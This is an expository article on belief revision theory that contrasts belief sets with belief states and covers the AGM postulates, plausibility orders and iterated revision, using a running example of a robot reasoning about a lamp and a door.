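# Belief states and belief sets: how an agent's partial knowledge is encoded, and what the encoding loses

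## Possible states, belief states and belief sets

A belief set contains all the sentences an agent believes, together with everything that follows from them. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. A belief state determines the agent's belief set and also how the agent will change its beliefs when it receives new information. The distinction belongs to belief revision, the study of how agents should make such changes. It matters because two agents with the same belief set can have different belief states, so they may end up with different beliefs after hearing the same report.

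Belief revision became a distinct subject in the mid-1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces it to computer scientists, who needed procedures for updating databases, and philosophers, who asked what rationality requires of someone who changes a belief. Isaac Levi was prominent among the philosophers in the 1970s. The field's central model, AGM, dates from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson and is named after their initials. It represents an agent by a belief set, and much later work concerns what that representation leaves out.

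### A robot and four worlds

A robot has left a room. Two facts about the room matter to it: p, "the lamp is on", and q, "the door is shut". The room stays as it is throughout, and only the robot's information changes. Two yes-or-no facts allow four combinations:

| World | p: the lamp is on | q: the door is shut |
|---|---|---|
| on-shut | true | true |
| on-open | true | false |
| off-shut | false | true |
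| off-open | false | false |

Each row is a world, a complete description of how things might be. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2026), in *Expressiveness of Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Change Operators*, define a world as an assignment of true or false to every basic fact. With n facts there are 2^n worlds, so ten facts give 1,024 and twenty give over a million. Some authors instead define a world as a set of sentences that any further sentence would contradict. The two definitions are equivalent because an assignment to the basic facts determines whether each sentence built from them is true.

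A proposition is a set of worlds. "The lamp is on" is the set containing on-shut and on-open. A set of four worlds has 2^4 = 16 subsets, so the robot's language can express 16 propositions, from the contradiction (true in no world) to the tautology (true in all four). The language has infinitely many sentences, because p, "p and p" and "not not p" are different strings, but sentences true in the same worlds express the same proposition. The usual symbols are ¬p for "not p", p ∧ q for "p and q", and p ∨ q for "p or q or both".

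A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences A if it is true in every world where all of A is true. Logicians write Cn(A) for the set of all consequences of A. Cn satisfies three conditions: every member of A is a consequence of A, adding premises never removes a consequence, and taking the consequences of Cn(A) yields nothing new. A set of sentences is closed if it contains all its consequences, that is, if A = Cn(A). A belief set is defined as a closed set of sentences.

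Suppose the robot believes that the lamp is on and the door is shut. Its belief set is Cn({p ∧ q}), or Cn(p ∧ q) for short, which contains p, q, p ∨ q, "p if and only if q" and much else. If logically equivalent sentences count as one proposition, the set contains exactly the eight propositions that include the world on-shut. The other eight are their negations, so the robot has an opinion on every question it can express in its language. A more cautious robot that believes only p accepts four propositions, rejects four and leaves eight open. Spohn (1988), in *Ordinal conditional functions*, calls this plain belief, in which an agent holds a proposition true, holds it false, or does neither. A belief set records only which of these three applies to each proposition.

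Closure is an idealization, since no person draws every consequence of what she believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi makes sense of it by reading a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing, which is more than she holds in mind. The idealization matters little when comparing belief states with belief sets, because it applies to the beliefs each one encodes.

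### Ruled out, or merely disbelieved

The robot believes that the lamp is on, but it may still allow that someone has switched the lamp off since it left. Because an agent can believe something without having ruled out every alternative, we need a possibility set as well as a belief set. The possibility set is the set of worlds the agent has not ruled out. If the robot has no firm information about the room, its possibility set contains all four worlds, even though it disbelieves three of them.

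Another robot knows that a switch in the door frame keeps the lamp on whenever the door is open. It has ruled out off-open, so its possibility set has three members. Suppose it too believes that the lamp is on and the door is shut. The two robots then have the same belief set, which includes p ∨ q. But the robot that knows the wiring has p ∨ q as firm information, while the other has it only as a consequence of something it could easily be wrong about.

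Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, build this difference into their definitions. They define knowledge as information the agent will not have to take back, and belief as what is true in the situations the agent finds most plausible. Further evidence may overturn a belief. Their example is an agent looking for faults in an electronic circuit. The agent sets the input lines, reads the output lines and compares the readings with those of a healthy circuit. After several tests, it knows that the set of faulty components fits all the readings so far. If every reading matches a healthy circuit, the agent may strongly believe that nothing is broken, but it doesn't know this, because some fault might appear only under inputs it has not tried. An agent that kept only its belief set would have no record of which faults were still possible, and so no way to choose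 the next test.

In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern also consider an agent with reliable sensors that observes something it already believed. Suppose the robot goes back and sees that the door is shut. Its belief set is still Cn(p ∧ q), but its possibility set has shrunk from four worlds to two, and q has changed from a belief into knowledge. Anyone who tracked only the belief set would conclude that the robot had learned nothing.

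### Belief states and the map Bel

A belief state is everything about an agent that determines what it believes now and how it will change its beliefs. Berger, Lehmann and Schlechta (1999), in *Preferred History Semantics for Iterated Updates*, also include whatever influences the agent's actions. Such definitions specify what a belief state does but not what it consists of. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, whose 1997 paper shifted revision from belief sets to belief states, also left this open. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) notes that they required only that every belief state have an associated belief set.

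The standard name for the rule that maps each belief state to its belief set is Bel. In *On the Representation of Darwiche and Pearl's Epistemic States*, Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez allow a belief state to be any object from which Bel extracts the agent's beliefs. They call a collection of such objects, together with its Bel, an epistemic space.

The most familiar concrete choice is a plausibility order, a ranking of the worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. Bel then works in two moves. Take the worlds at the top of the order, and collect every sentence that is true in all of them. Here are two orders over the robot's four worlds:

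| Place in the order | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| Most plausible | on-shut | on-shut |
| Second | on-open | off-shut |
| Third | off-shut | on-open |
| Least plausible | off-open | off-open |

Both orders have on-shut alone at the top, so Bel gives Cn(p ∧ q) for both. The two robots therefore accept the same eight propositions and reject the other eight, and no one could tell them apart by asking about the lamp and the door.

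The two robots still differ in how sure they are of each belief. A robot with order A is surer that the lamp is on than that the door is closed, while a robot with order B is surer about the door. The interviewer could find this out by asking what each robot would believe if it learned that p and q are not both true. With order A the robot would conclude that the door is open, and with order B that the lamp is off. A disposition to believe one thing on learning another is a conditional belief. *Belief Revision with General Epistemic States* describes a belief state in Darwiche and Pearl's sense as a belief set plus a set of conditional beliefs, with the plausibility order as an indirect way of capturing both.

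A bare order over all four worlds does not capture the possibility set. The world off-open comes last in both columns, but a world in last place may still be possible. To mark a world as ruled out, one can order only the members of the possibility set or add a special value for impossible worlds. Friedman and Halpern discuss the second option in connection with ranking functions, which give each world a number (0 for the most plausible) instead of just a position in the order. A world with rank infinity is impossible. Spohn, who introduced ranking functions, did without the infinite rank because he did not want any world to count as impossible. This philosophical disagreement matters in practice because, without an infinite rank or some substitute, the ranking cannot distinguish what the agent knows from what it very firmly believes.

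Orders are the standard example of a belief state, but there are others. Delgrande et al. (2025) assign each world a probability, which is the agent's degree of belief that it is the actual world. In *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies*, the belief state is a theory made of default assumptions with preferences among them, and Bel collects the conclusions the agent accepts from it. As with orders, two different states may induce the same belief set, so a rule for revising states does not give a rule for revising belief sets.

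### Where the information goes

Bel first selects the most plausible worlds, then returns the set of sentences true in all of them. With finitely many facts, the second step loses no information, so any loss comes from the first.

The belief set determines W, the set of most plausible worlds. Each world has a sentence that is true only in that world. For on-open, the sentence is p ∧ ¬q. Joining such sentences with "or" produces a sentence true in exactly the worlds one chooses. For example, (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q) is true only in on-open and off-shut. Let s be the sentence built this way for W. The agent believes s because it is true throughout W, and s is false in every world outside W. The worlds in which all the agent's beliefs are true are therefore exactly the members of W, so W can be recovered from the belief set.

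If we start from a closed set K, take the worlds where everything in K is true, and collect the sentences true in all of those worlds, we also get K back, because each of those sentences is a consequence of K and K already contains its consequences. Belief sets and sets of worlds therefore match one to one, and the robot has 16 of each. One of the 16 belief sets is inconsistent. It contains every sentence and matches the empty set of worlds. Bel never produces it from a plausibility order, because every such order has at least one most plausible world.

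This match explains why the literature often switches between sentences, belief sets and sets of worlds without comment, which can puzzle newcomers. Berger and colleagues say they treat the three as interchangeable because they work only with the finite case. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates* even defines a belief set as a single sentence from which all the agent's other beliefs follow.

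All the loss therefore occurs when Bel picks out the most plausible worlds and discards the rest of the order. The belief set records only which worlds are at the top. Cn(p ∧ q) does not determine whether on-open is more plausible than off-shut, or whether the robot has ruled out off-open. It is compatible with any arrangement of those three worlds below on-shut.

The more an agent believes, the less its belief set shows about how it would revise its beliefs if some of them turned out to be false. If an agent believes only tautologies, all its worlds are tied at the top, so the entire order can be recovered from its belief set. If an agent has a belief about everything, one world is at the top, and the belief set doesn't show how the others are ordered below it.

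### When there are infinitely many facts

The one-to-one match depends on having finitely many facts. Suppose the robot's language has a separate fact for every minute from now on ("the lamp is on at minute 1", "the lamp is on at minute 2" and so on), while each sentence is still finite. A world now specifies whether the lamp is on at every one of those minutes.

Two agents can have different sets of most plausible worlds but the same belief set. Suppose one agent finds all worlds equally plausible, and the other does too, except that it considers the world m, in which the lamp stays on forever, less plausible than the rest. Their belief sets are the same because, with infinitely many basic facts, no set of sentences picks out all the worlds but one, as Gabbay and Schlechta prove in *Logical tools for handling change in agent-based systems* (2008).

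Any sentence that is true in every world other than m is also true in m. The sentence is finite, so it mentions only finitely many minutes, say none after minute 100. Some other world agrees with m up to minute 100 but has the lamp off at minute 101. The sentence is true in that world, and it mentions nothing on which that world and m differ, so it must be true in m as well. Both agents therefore believe only the tautologies. The second agent also disbelieves that the lamp will stay on forever, but no sentence or set of sentences in its language excludes only that case.

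Counting shows that such cases are typical. If a language has as many basic facts as there are whole numbers, it has the same number of sentences, and so at most as many belief sets as there are real numbers. There are as many worlds as real numbers, and by Cantor's theorem there are more sets of worlds than worlds. Most sets of worlds must therefore share their belief set with other sets.

Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta show in *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* that the mismatch can make revision violate the AGM postulates, the model's conditions on rational revision. Their agent starts out believing in one particular world and, on receiving news, moves to the nearest worlds that fit it. The first piece of news leaves open an infinite set X of nearby worlds and two more distant ones, m1 and m2, with m2 the nearer of the two. The agent moves to X, but no set of sentences picks out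 X alone, and the resulting belief set is also compatible with m1 and m2. The agent then learns that the actual world is either m1 or m2. If it adds this to its belief set, it ends up undecided between them, although it would have chosen m2 if it had received both pieces of news at once. The postulates require the same result either way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that belief sets and sets of worlds match one to one, without restricting the claim to finite languages. The claim is correct for the robot with its two facts but too strong for infinite languages.

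### The same words with other meanings

In the original papers, "belief state" has several meanings, some of them incompatible. In early revision theory, it meant a set of sentences, as did "epistemic state". Gärdenfors modeled an individual's epistemic state that way in his 1988 book, and the Stanford entry still opens by representing a belief state that way. Logicians call a closed set of sentences a theory, and some epistemologists have called it a corpus or a knowledge set.

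Richer notions are older than AGM, however. In work from 1974 and 1980, Levi divided an inquirer's "doxastic state" into a state of full belief and a "confirmational commitment", a function that specifies the inquirer's judgments of probability. In 1988, Spohn offered a theory of epistemic states that were more than sets of sentences, on the ground that AGM can generally account for only one step of revision. After Darwiche and Pearl, the richer sense became the usual one in work on repeated revision. *A Conditional Perspective for Iterated Belief Contraction* (2019) describes an epistemic state, "sometimes also called belief state", as holding all the information the agent's belief apparatus needs. In automated planning, where a program works out a course of action in advance, a belief state is instead the set of states the system might be in, or a probability distribution over them.

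From here on each term has one meaning:

| Where the phrase occurs | What "belief state" means there | Term used below |
|---|---|---|
| Early revision theory | a closed set of sentences | belief set |
| Planning without probabilities | the set of states not yet ruled out | possibility set |
| Planning with probabilities | a probability distribution over states | belief state |
| Work on repeated revision | whatever fixes present beliefs and future changes | belief state |

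The sources differ in more than wording on one point, which is whether AGM identifies an agent with its belief set. Berger and colleagues hold that it does. On their view, AGM treats an agent with the same beliefs at two different times as being in the same state both times, so the agent must respond to the same news in the same way. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) likewise presents AGM as the special case in which belief states are belief sets and Bel leaves them unchanged. The Stanford entry reads AGM more generously, allowing two people to share a belief set but differ in the "selection mechanism" that determines which beliefs they give up first. On that reading, AGM has a place for the missing information in the rule for revising the belief set, rather than in the set itself.

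Under the definition used here, the selection mechanism is part of the belief state because it helps determine how the agent will change its mind. Friedman and Halpern think it is reasonable to leave that information in the revision rule if the agent revises only once. But they argue that learning something may also change the agent's relative confidence in its beliefs, and then there is no reason to expect the old rule to fit the next revision.

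## Why a belief set does not settle what to believe next

A revision operator ∗ takes a belief set K and a new sentence φ and returns a new belief set, K ∗ φ. Suppose the robot believes that the lamp is on (p) and the door is shut (q), and then learns that the lamp is off. It can't just add ¬p, because its beliefs would then contradict each other. Removing only p doesn't work either, because the belief set is closed under logical consequence and so also contains q and "if the door is shut, the lamp is on", which together imply p. The robot must also give up one of these two beliefs, and logic does not determine which.

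*Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) describes the usual way of splitting revision into two steps. The agent first removes whatever contradicts the new information (contraction), then adds the new information and draws the consequences (expansion). Expanding a belief set K by a sentence φ always gives K + φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}), the set of logical consequences of K and φ together, so the agent only makes choices during contraction.

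### The eight postulates

AGM leaves those choices to the agent but sets eight conditions that a rational operator should meet. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) lists them in the following form, and the names come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ φ = Cn(K ∗ φ) | The result is a belief set. |
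| Success | φ ∈ K ∗ φ | The agent believes the news. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ φ ⊆ K + φ | The agent adopts nothing beyond what its old beliefs and the news jointly imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K + φ ⊆ K ∗ φ | If the news is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all. |
| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is K ∗ φ | Only contradictory news can produce contradictory beliefs. |
| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are equivalent, K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ | The wording of the news makes no difference. |
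| Superexpansion | K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K ∗ φ) + ψ | Learning φ and ψ together yields nothing beyond revising by φ and then adding ψ. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ K ∗ φ, then (K ∗ φ) + ψ ⊆ K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) | If ψ is consistent with the beliefs held after learning φ, learning both together yields everything that adding ψ would. |

When the news φ is consistent with the old belief set K, K and φ alone determine the new belief set. Inclusion allows the agent to believe at most K + φ, and Vacuity requires it to believe at least K + φ, so the result is exactly K + φ. For example, a robot that believes only that the lamp is on (p), and then learns that the door is shut (q), must end up with Cn(p ∧ q) under every AGM operator.

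Some authors reject even this much. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, consider someone who believes that an object is red because it looks red, and who then learns that red lamps are shining on it. The news does not contradict her belief, since red things also look red in red light, but it removes her reason for the belief. She should therefore give the belief up, which Vacuity forbids. A defender of AGM could reply that anyone who trusts her eyes also believes that the lighting is normal, so the news does contradict her beliefs. That reply works only if belief sets include beliefs that rule out every way in which evidence might mislead.

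Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, drop Vacuity for a different reason. They give each world a range of plausibility instead of a single place in an order, and when two worlds' ranges overlap, neither counts as more plausible. In the robot's terms, their example is an agent that believes "if the lamp is on, the door is shut" and learns that the door is open. The agent does not conclude that the lamp is off, because the world with the lamp on and the door open has a range that overlaps with that of the world with the lamp off and the door open.

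### When the news conflicts

Now suppose K contains ¬φ. Then K + φ is the inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence, so Inclusion excludes nothing. Vacuity does not apply, because its condition fails. The only remaining requirements for this one piece of news are that the new beliefs be closed and consistent and include φ. In terms of worlds, the result can be any non-empty set of worlds in which φ is true.

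Suppose the robot believes p (the lamp is on) and q (the door is shut), and is then told that at least one of them is false. Three worlds fit the news: on-open, off-shut and off-open. Each non-empty subset of these worlds gives a candidate for the new belief set, so there are seven candidates. In one, the robot believes the lamp is on and the door is open. In another, it believes the lamp is off and the door is shut. In the least informative, it believes only the news.

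Superexpansion and Subexpansion tie the robot's response to one report to its responses to related reports, but they do not eliminate any of the seven. If the robot responds to "not both" by keeping p and giving up q, it must do the same on learning that exactly one of p and q is true. That report adds only that at least one of them is true, which the robot would already believe after learning "not both". Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief Part I*, calls these two postulates dispositional because they relate what an agent would believe after different reports. They place no limit on how far its new beliefs may depart from its old ones.

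The eight postulates are weak enough to allow extreme operators. One such operator adds the news to the old beliefs when the two are consistent, and otherwise keeps only the news and its consequences. Both Rott and the Stanford Encyclopedia point out that it satisfies all eight postulates. If a robot using it believed that the lamp was on and the door was shut, then learning that the lamp was off would make it stop believing that the door was shut.

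According to Aravanis, the core idea behind the AGM postulates is minimal change, the principle of altering one's beliefs as little as possible. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott argues against the view that theories of belief revision rest on that principle. When news conflicts with old beliefs, Rott's view is better supported, because the operator just described counts as rational. Further postulates can protect beliefs unrelated to the news. AGM does not include them, though the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that they are compatible with it.

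### The firmer belief survives

Friedman and Halpern argue that revision can't be a function of the belief set and the news alone, using an agent that believes p and q and then learns "not both". The agent should keep whichever belief it held more strongly. They write the two possible results as Cn(p) and Cn(q), but Success requires the result to include the news, so in full they are Cn(p ∧ ¬q) and Cn(¬p ∧ q), both of which are among the seven candidates. The old belief set is Cn(p ∧ q) in either case, because sentences about lamps and doors can't express how strongly the agent holds each belief.

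An agent can make this choice by rule once it has an entrenchment ordering, which ranks sentences by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. In one version of AGM that Huber presents, the agent has both a belief set and such an ordering. When it learns φ, it keeps every belief more entrenched than ¬φ, adds φ and draws the consequences.

For the robot, ¬φ is p ∧ q. A conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct, because giving up either conjunct gives up the whole. If q is less entrenched than p, then p ∧ q is only as entrenched as q, so the robot keeps p and drops q. It then uses p and the news to infer that the door is open. If p is less entrenched than q, the robot keeps q, drops p, and infers that the lamp is off. If p and q are equally entrenched, the robot drops both.

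Pollock and Gillies reach a similar conclusion by looking at the arguments for a belief. Suppose an agent has an argument against P and then acquires one for P. If nothing else interferes, it should come to believe P only if the new argument is stronger. Two agents may accept the same propositions but have arguments of different strengths, so the same new argument can convince one and not the other. This criticism is more radical than Friedman and Halpern's, because an agent whose old argument is stronger does not accept P at all. Pollock and Gillies conclude that an operator on belief sets makes no sense, and that revision should work on the whole network of an agent's arguments, including the defeated ones.

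### A plausibility order behind every operator

Friedman and Halpern's criticism might seem to show that AGM leaves out firmness of belief altogether. A theorem that goes back to Adam Grove (1988) and to Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon (1991) shows where it has gone. Booth and Varzinczak state it for languages with finitely many facts. An operator satisfies the postulates if and only if there is, for each belief set K, a plausibility order that meets two conditions:

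- The most plausible worlds of all are exactly those in which everything in K is true.
- For any news φ, the worlds compatible with K ∗ φ are the most plausible of the worlds in which φ is true.

Grove's original version uses nested spheres of worlds instead of an order. The innermost sphere holds the worlds compatible with K, and each larger sphere adds less plausible ones. When the agent receives new information, its new beliefs are determined by the worlds compatible with that information in the smallest sphere that contains any.

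In one direction the theorem gives a recipe for revision. Cross out the worlds that the news excludes and believe whatever is true in the best of those that remain. Order A ranks on-open second, after on-shut, and order B ranks off-shut second. Add a flat order, in which on-shut comes first and the other three worlds tie. The table shows what the robot would believe about the lamp and the door in each case:

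| News | Order A | Order B | Flat order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is off | lamp off, door shut | lamp off, door shut | lamp off |
| The door is open | lamp on, door open | lamp on, door open | door open |
| Not both p and q | lamp on, door open | lamp off, door shut | only the news |
| Exactly one of p and q | lamp on, door open | lamp off, door shut | only the news |

The flat order yields the operator that discards all earlier beliefs when new information conflicts with them. Orders A and B yield the same beliefs for fourteen of the sixteen propositions the robot could learn, and differ only on "not both" and "exactly one". An observer could watch two robots, one using A and the other B, for a long time without noticing any difference.

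Conversely, we can recover the order from the operator. To compare on-open with off-shut, we revise K by the sentence that is true in only those two worlds. If only on-open is compatible with the result, on-open is more plausible. If both are, they are equally plausible. The postulates guarantee that the comparisons for all pairs of worlds form a single order, and that this order reproduces every other revision of K. The theorem shows that an agent that satisfies the postulates revises as if it had such an order, but it doesn't show what the agent stores in its memory.

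The operator therefore holds the information missing from the belief set. When K and φ conflict, the new beliefs also depend on the order that the operator associates with K, and K fixes only the top of that order. A reader could miss this dependence because the notation K ∗ φ does not show the order. Friedman and Halpern add that the postulates impose no connection between the orders for different belief sets. The robot has fifteen consistent belief sets, so an AGM operator for it amounts to at least fifteen orders, and the order for Cn(p ∧ q) may have nothing in common with the order for Cn(p ∧ ¬q).

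### Two histories in a changing room

So far the room has stayed the same. Berger and colleagues argue that if the world can change, treating a belief set as the whole of an agent's state is "certainly unreasonable". Suppose one robot starts with no opinions, learns that the lamp is on (p), and later that the door is shut (q). A second robot learns the same facts in the opposite order. Both assume that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of change, so both end up with the belief set Cn(p ∧ q). Then both learn, reliably, that p and q are not both true now.

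Something in the room must have changed. Berger and colleagues expect each robot to keep its more recent information, so the first should still believe that the door is shut and the second that the lamp is on. The robots should now disagree, even though they had the same beliefs and received the same news.

The argument assumes that fresher information is safer, which the same paper's formal model allows but does not require. In the model, an agent explains its reports by histories, which are sequences of worlds, and believes what is true at the end of the histories it ranks best. A history always ranks above any longer one that contains it. For these reports, the best histories have two worlds. Three of them start at on-shut and end in one of the other worlds, and they explain the reports in either order. The history from on-open to off-shut explains only the first robot's reports, and the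 reverse history explains only the second's. So two robots with the same ranking can disagree only if it places one of these last two histories at least as high as the best of the three they share.

A belief set does not settle what to believe next even if its sentences are dated. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern argue that the world can change under revision as long as the truth of each sentence stays fixed. "The lamp is on at noon" is such a sentence. Suppose the robots received their first two reports at noon and at one o'clock. Since both assumed that nothing had changed, both believe that the lamp was on and the door shut at both times. They differ in which of these dated facts they observed and which they inferred, but a belief set does not record that difference.

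### Part of the state, or part of the policy?

Berger and colleagues take no position on whether belief sets are enough when the world stays the same. The plain belief set can be defended in that case, but the defense depends on what kind of function a revision operator is. Rott distinguishes two kinds. A one-argument operator is tied to a single, fixed belief set, so it takes only a piece of news and returns the new beliefs. A two-argument operator takes any belief set together with any news.

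Rott reads AGM as a theory of one-argument operators, even though its founders sometimes wrote theirs with two arguments. On this reading, the robots with orders A and B have the same belief set but different operators, both of which must satisfy the postulates. AGM therefore does not require agents with the same beliefs to respond alike. Rott thinks critics, including Daniel Lehmann, a co-author of the argument about changing worlds, are wrong to accuse the founders of holding that view. This seems a fair defense of the 1985 theory, but it also limits what the theory covers, because a one-argument operator returns a new belief set without an operator for revising it.

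A two-argument operator does supply one, so it could serve as a policy that the agent keeps for life. Rott sees the appeal, since what someone believes may depend on which articles she happened to read in the morning paper, whereas her sense of which beliefs matter most is more stable. The idea is also technically sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a small change to the standard definitions lets one selection function serve every belief set without constraining revision beyond the AGM postulates.

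The trouble, as Friedman and Halpern object, is that such an agent must respond in the same way whenever it has the same beliefs, even if it has since learned something that changed how firmly it holds them. Their example uses a ranking function, with infinity for an impossible world. The robot begins with order B and then looks at the lamp, which is on. Its sensors are reliable, so it now rules out the two worlds in which the lamp is off:

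| World | Rank before looking | Rank after looking |
|---|---|---|
| on-shut | 0 | 0 |
| off-shut | 1 | infinity |
| on-open | 2 | 2 |
| off-open | 3 | infinity |

The firmness of a belief is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is false. Before looking, the robot believed p with firmness 1 and q with firmness 2, so learning "not both" would have made it give up p. After looking, it believes p with infinite firmness, so the same news would make it give up q instead. The room did not change, and the robot's belief set was Cn(p ∧ q) both before and after it looked. A two-argument operator on belief sets returns only one result for Cn(p ∧ q) and "not both", so no such operator describes this robot.

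The example requires only that seeing the lamp makes the robot somewhat more confident that it is on, so that off-shut becomes less plausible than on-open. One could deny that the robot learned anything from looking. Under a postulate Lehmann proposed in 1995, learning what one already believes makes no difference to later revisions. Friedman and Halpern hold that one cannot judge this postulate without first deciding what an observation is. Their robot treats observations as knowledge, which is a stronger assumption than the example needs.

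Huber gives a case in which the belief set does change. Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday, and she trusts weather forecasts completely. On Monday she learns that the forecast is for rain on both days, so she gives up her least entrenched belief, that Wednesday will be sunny. Tuesday then turns out sunny. Either forecasts are not always reliable or she misheard this one. She cannot use her original entrenchment ordering to choose between these explanations, because she formed her belief about the forecast only on Monday and has not updated the ordering since. A fixed two-argument policy would give her an answer, but that answer would not depend on how she arrived at her present beliefs.

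According to Huber, the problem is that Sophia has a belief set and an ordering before the revision, but only a belief set afterwards. Gärdenfors and Rott's "principle of categorical matching" requires the result of a revision to be the same kind of object as its starting point. So if the ordering helps determine the revision, the revision must also produce a new ordering. Darwiche and Pearl's postulates constrain how the new ordering may differ from the old one.

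Rott's own proposal removes the division between state and policy by making a belief state a one-argument function that takes a sequence of news and returns a belief set. The empty sequence gives the agent's present beliefs. After the agent has received a sequence Φ, its new state is the function ∗′ for which ∗′(Ψ) = ∗(Φ · Ψ), where Φ · Ψ is Φ followed by Ψ. Such a function can return the same belief set for "p, then q" and "q, then p", but different belief sets when "not both" is added to the end of each sequence.

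## Revising beliefs more than once

The AGM postulates rule out few of the absurd ways an agent could respond to a sequence of news. Suppose an agent learns α and then β. If β is consistent with what the agent believes after learning α, the result must be the same as learning "α and β" at once. *Parallel Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Jin, 2012) repeats an earlier observation that this is AGM's only interesting consequence for successive revisions. If β conflicts with what the agent believes after learning α, the agent must accept β, but AGM doesn't require its other beliefs to be related to the ones it would have had without learning α.

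Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that AGM therefore fails to protect an agent's conditional beliefs. They propose four more postulates, C1 to C4, and much of the later work on repeated, or "iterated", revision builds on them.

### Four postulates for two reports

Darwiche and Pearl first published the postulates in 1994, for an operator that revises belief sets. In that version, K ∗ α ∗ β is the belief set of an agent that starts with K, learns α and then learns β.

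| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If β implies α, then K ∗ α ∗ β = K ∗ β | A later report that implies the earlier one makes it redundant. |
| C2 | If β implies ¬α, then K ∗ α ∗ β = K ∗ β | A later report that contradicts the earlier one cancels it. |
| C3 | If α ∈ K ∗ β, then α ∈ K ∗ α ∗ β | If β alone would make the agent believe α, it also believes α after hearing α and then β. |
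| C4 | If ¬α ∉ K ∗ β, then ¬α ∉ K ∗ α ∗ β | If β alone would not make the agent reject α, hearing α first does not change that. |

Suppose someone hears that a bird is nesting in her chimney, and then that a jackdaw is nesting there. C1 requires her to believe what she would have believed if she had heard only about the jackdaw. If she hears that the nine o'clock train is running and then that it is not, C2 requires her to believe what she would have believed if she had heard only the second announcement.

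C3 applies, for example, when news of a rail strike would make her believe that the roads are busy. If she first hears that the roads are busy and then hears about the strike, she must still believe that they are busy. C4 applies when the strike would leave her undecided about something, such as whether it will rain. If she hears a forecast of rain and then hears about the strike, she must not come to believe that it will stay dry.

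### Why C2 needs more than a belief set

The 1994 version turned out to be inconsistent with AGM. Freund and Lehmann (2002), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, a paper they wrote in 1994, give a short proof that no operator on belief sets satisfies both C2 and the AGM postulates:

1. Let α be a contradiction and β a tautology. A tautology implies the negation of any contradiction, so C2 applies, and K ∗ α ∗ β = K ∗ β for every K.
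2. By Success and Closure, K ∗ α is the inconsistent belief set, whatever K was. Call it K⊥. Then K ∗ β = K⊥ ∗ β for every K.
3. By Inclusion and Vacuity, revising a consistent belief set by a tautology leaves it as it was. So K ∗ β = K for every consistent K.
4. Every consistent K is therefore equal to K⊥ ∗ β, which is a single belief set. But there are many consistent belief sets.

The conflict also arises without contradictions. This matters because one might dismiss this proof on the grounds that nobody learns a contradiction. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2006), for example, allows only consistent news and consistent belief sets.

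Three of the robot's worlds are w1 (on-shut), w2 (on-open) and w3 (off-shut). One agent believes that the actual world is w2, and another believes that it is w3. Both learn that it is w1, so both have the belief set Cn(p ∧ q). Then both learn that it is not w1. This contradicts the previous report, so by C2 they must end up as if they had never heard about w1. "Not w1" is consistent with what each agent originally believed, so on its own it would have changed neither agent's mind. C2 therefore sends the first agent back to w2 and the second back to w3. But a function of belief sets receives the same input in both cases, Cn(p ∧ q) and "not w1", so it can return only one result.

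The other three postulates do not create this problem. Jin and Thielscher (2006) prove in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* that all three hold for amnesic revision, the extreme operator described earlier that keeps only the new information when it conflicts with existing beliefs. Amnesic revision acts on belief sets and violates C2. In the example above, both agents would end up believing only "not w1".

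### The 1997 repair

In their 1997 paper, Darwiche and Pearl made revision a function from belief states to belief states. For a belief state Ψ, C2 now requires Bel(Ψ ∗ α ∗ β) = Bel(Ψ ∗ β) whenever β implies ¬α. They also weakened the AGM postulate on equivalent sentences. The version then common required agents with the same belief set who learned equivalent sentences to end up with the same belief set. The new version requires this only of agents in the same belief state.

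This blocks the proof. After learning w1, the first agent can rank w1 first, then w2, then w3, while the second ranks w1 first, then w3, then w2. They have the same belief set but different belief states, so the same new information can lead them to different beliefs about which world is actual.

Researchers disagree about how far this departs from AGM. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, describe it as a slight deviation. Jin and Thielscher see it as a faithful reading of AGM, because the original postulates don't relate revisions of different belief sets. Nayak, Pagnucco and Peppas propose another repair, which keeps belief sets and puts the missing information in the revision function instead of the belief state. The function changes as news arrives, so an agent that returns to an earlier belief set may have a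 different function from the one it had before.

Booth and Meyer found a gap in the new postulate on equivalent news. The postulate guarantees that if two robots start in the same belief state and one learns p while the other learns ¬¬p, they will have the same belief set, but their new belief states may still differ. Their beliefs could then diverge after the next report just because of a double negation. Booth and Meyer close the gap by requiring equivalent news to produce the same plausibility order.

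Like the AGM postulates, C1 to C4 correspond to conditions on plausibility orders. AGM determines only which worlds come out on top after the agent learns α. The new conditions restrict how the rest of the order may change:

| Condition | Pair of worlds | After the agent learns α |
|---|---|---|
| CR1 | α is true in both | Their relative order stays the same. |
| CR2 | α is false in both | Their relative order stays the same. |
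| CR3 | α is true in v and false in w, and v is more plausible | v is still more plausible. |
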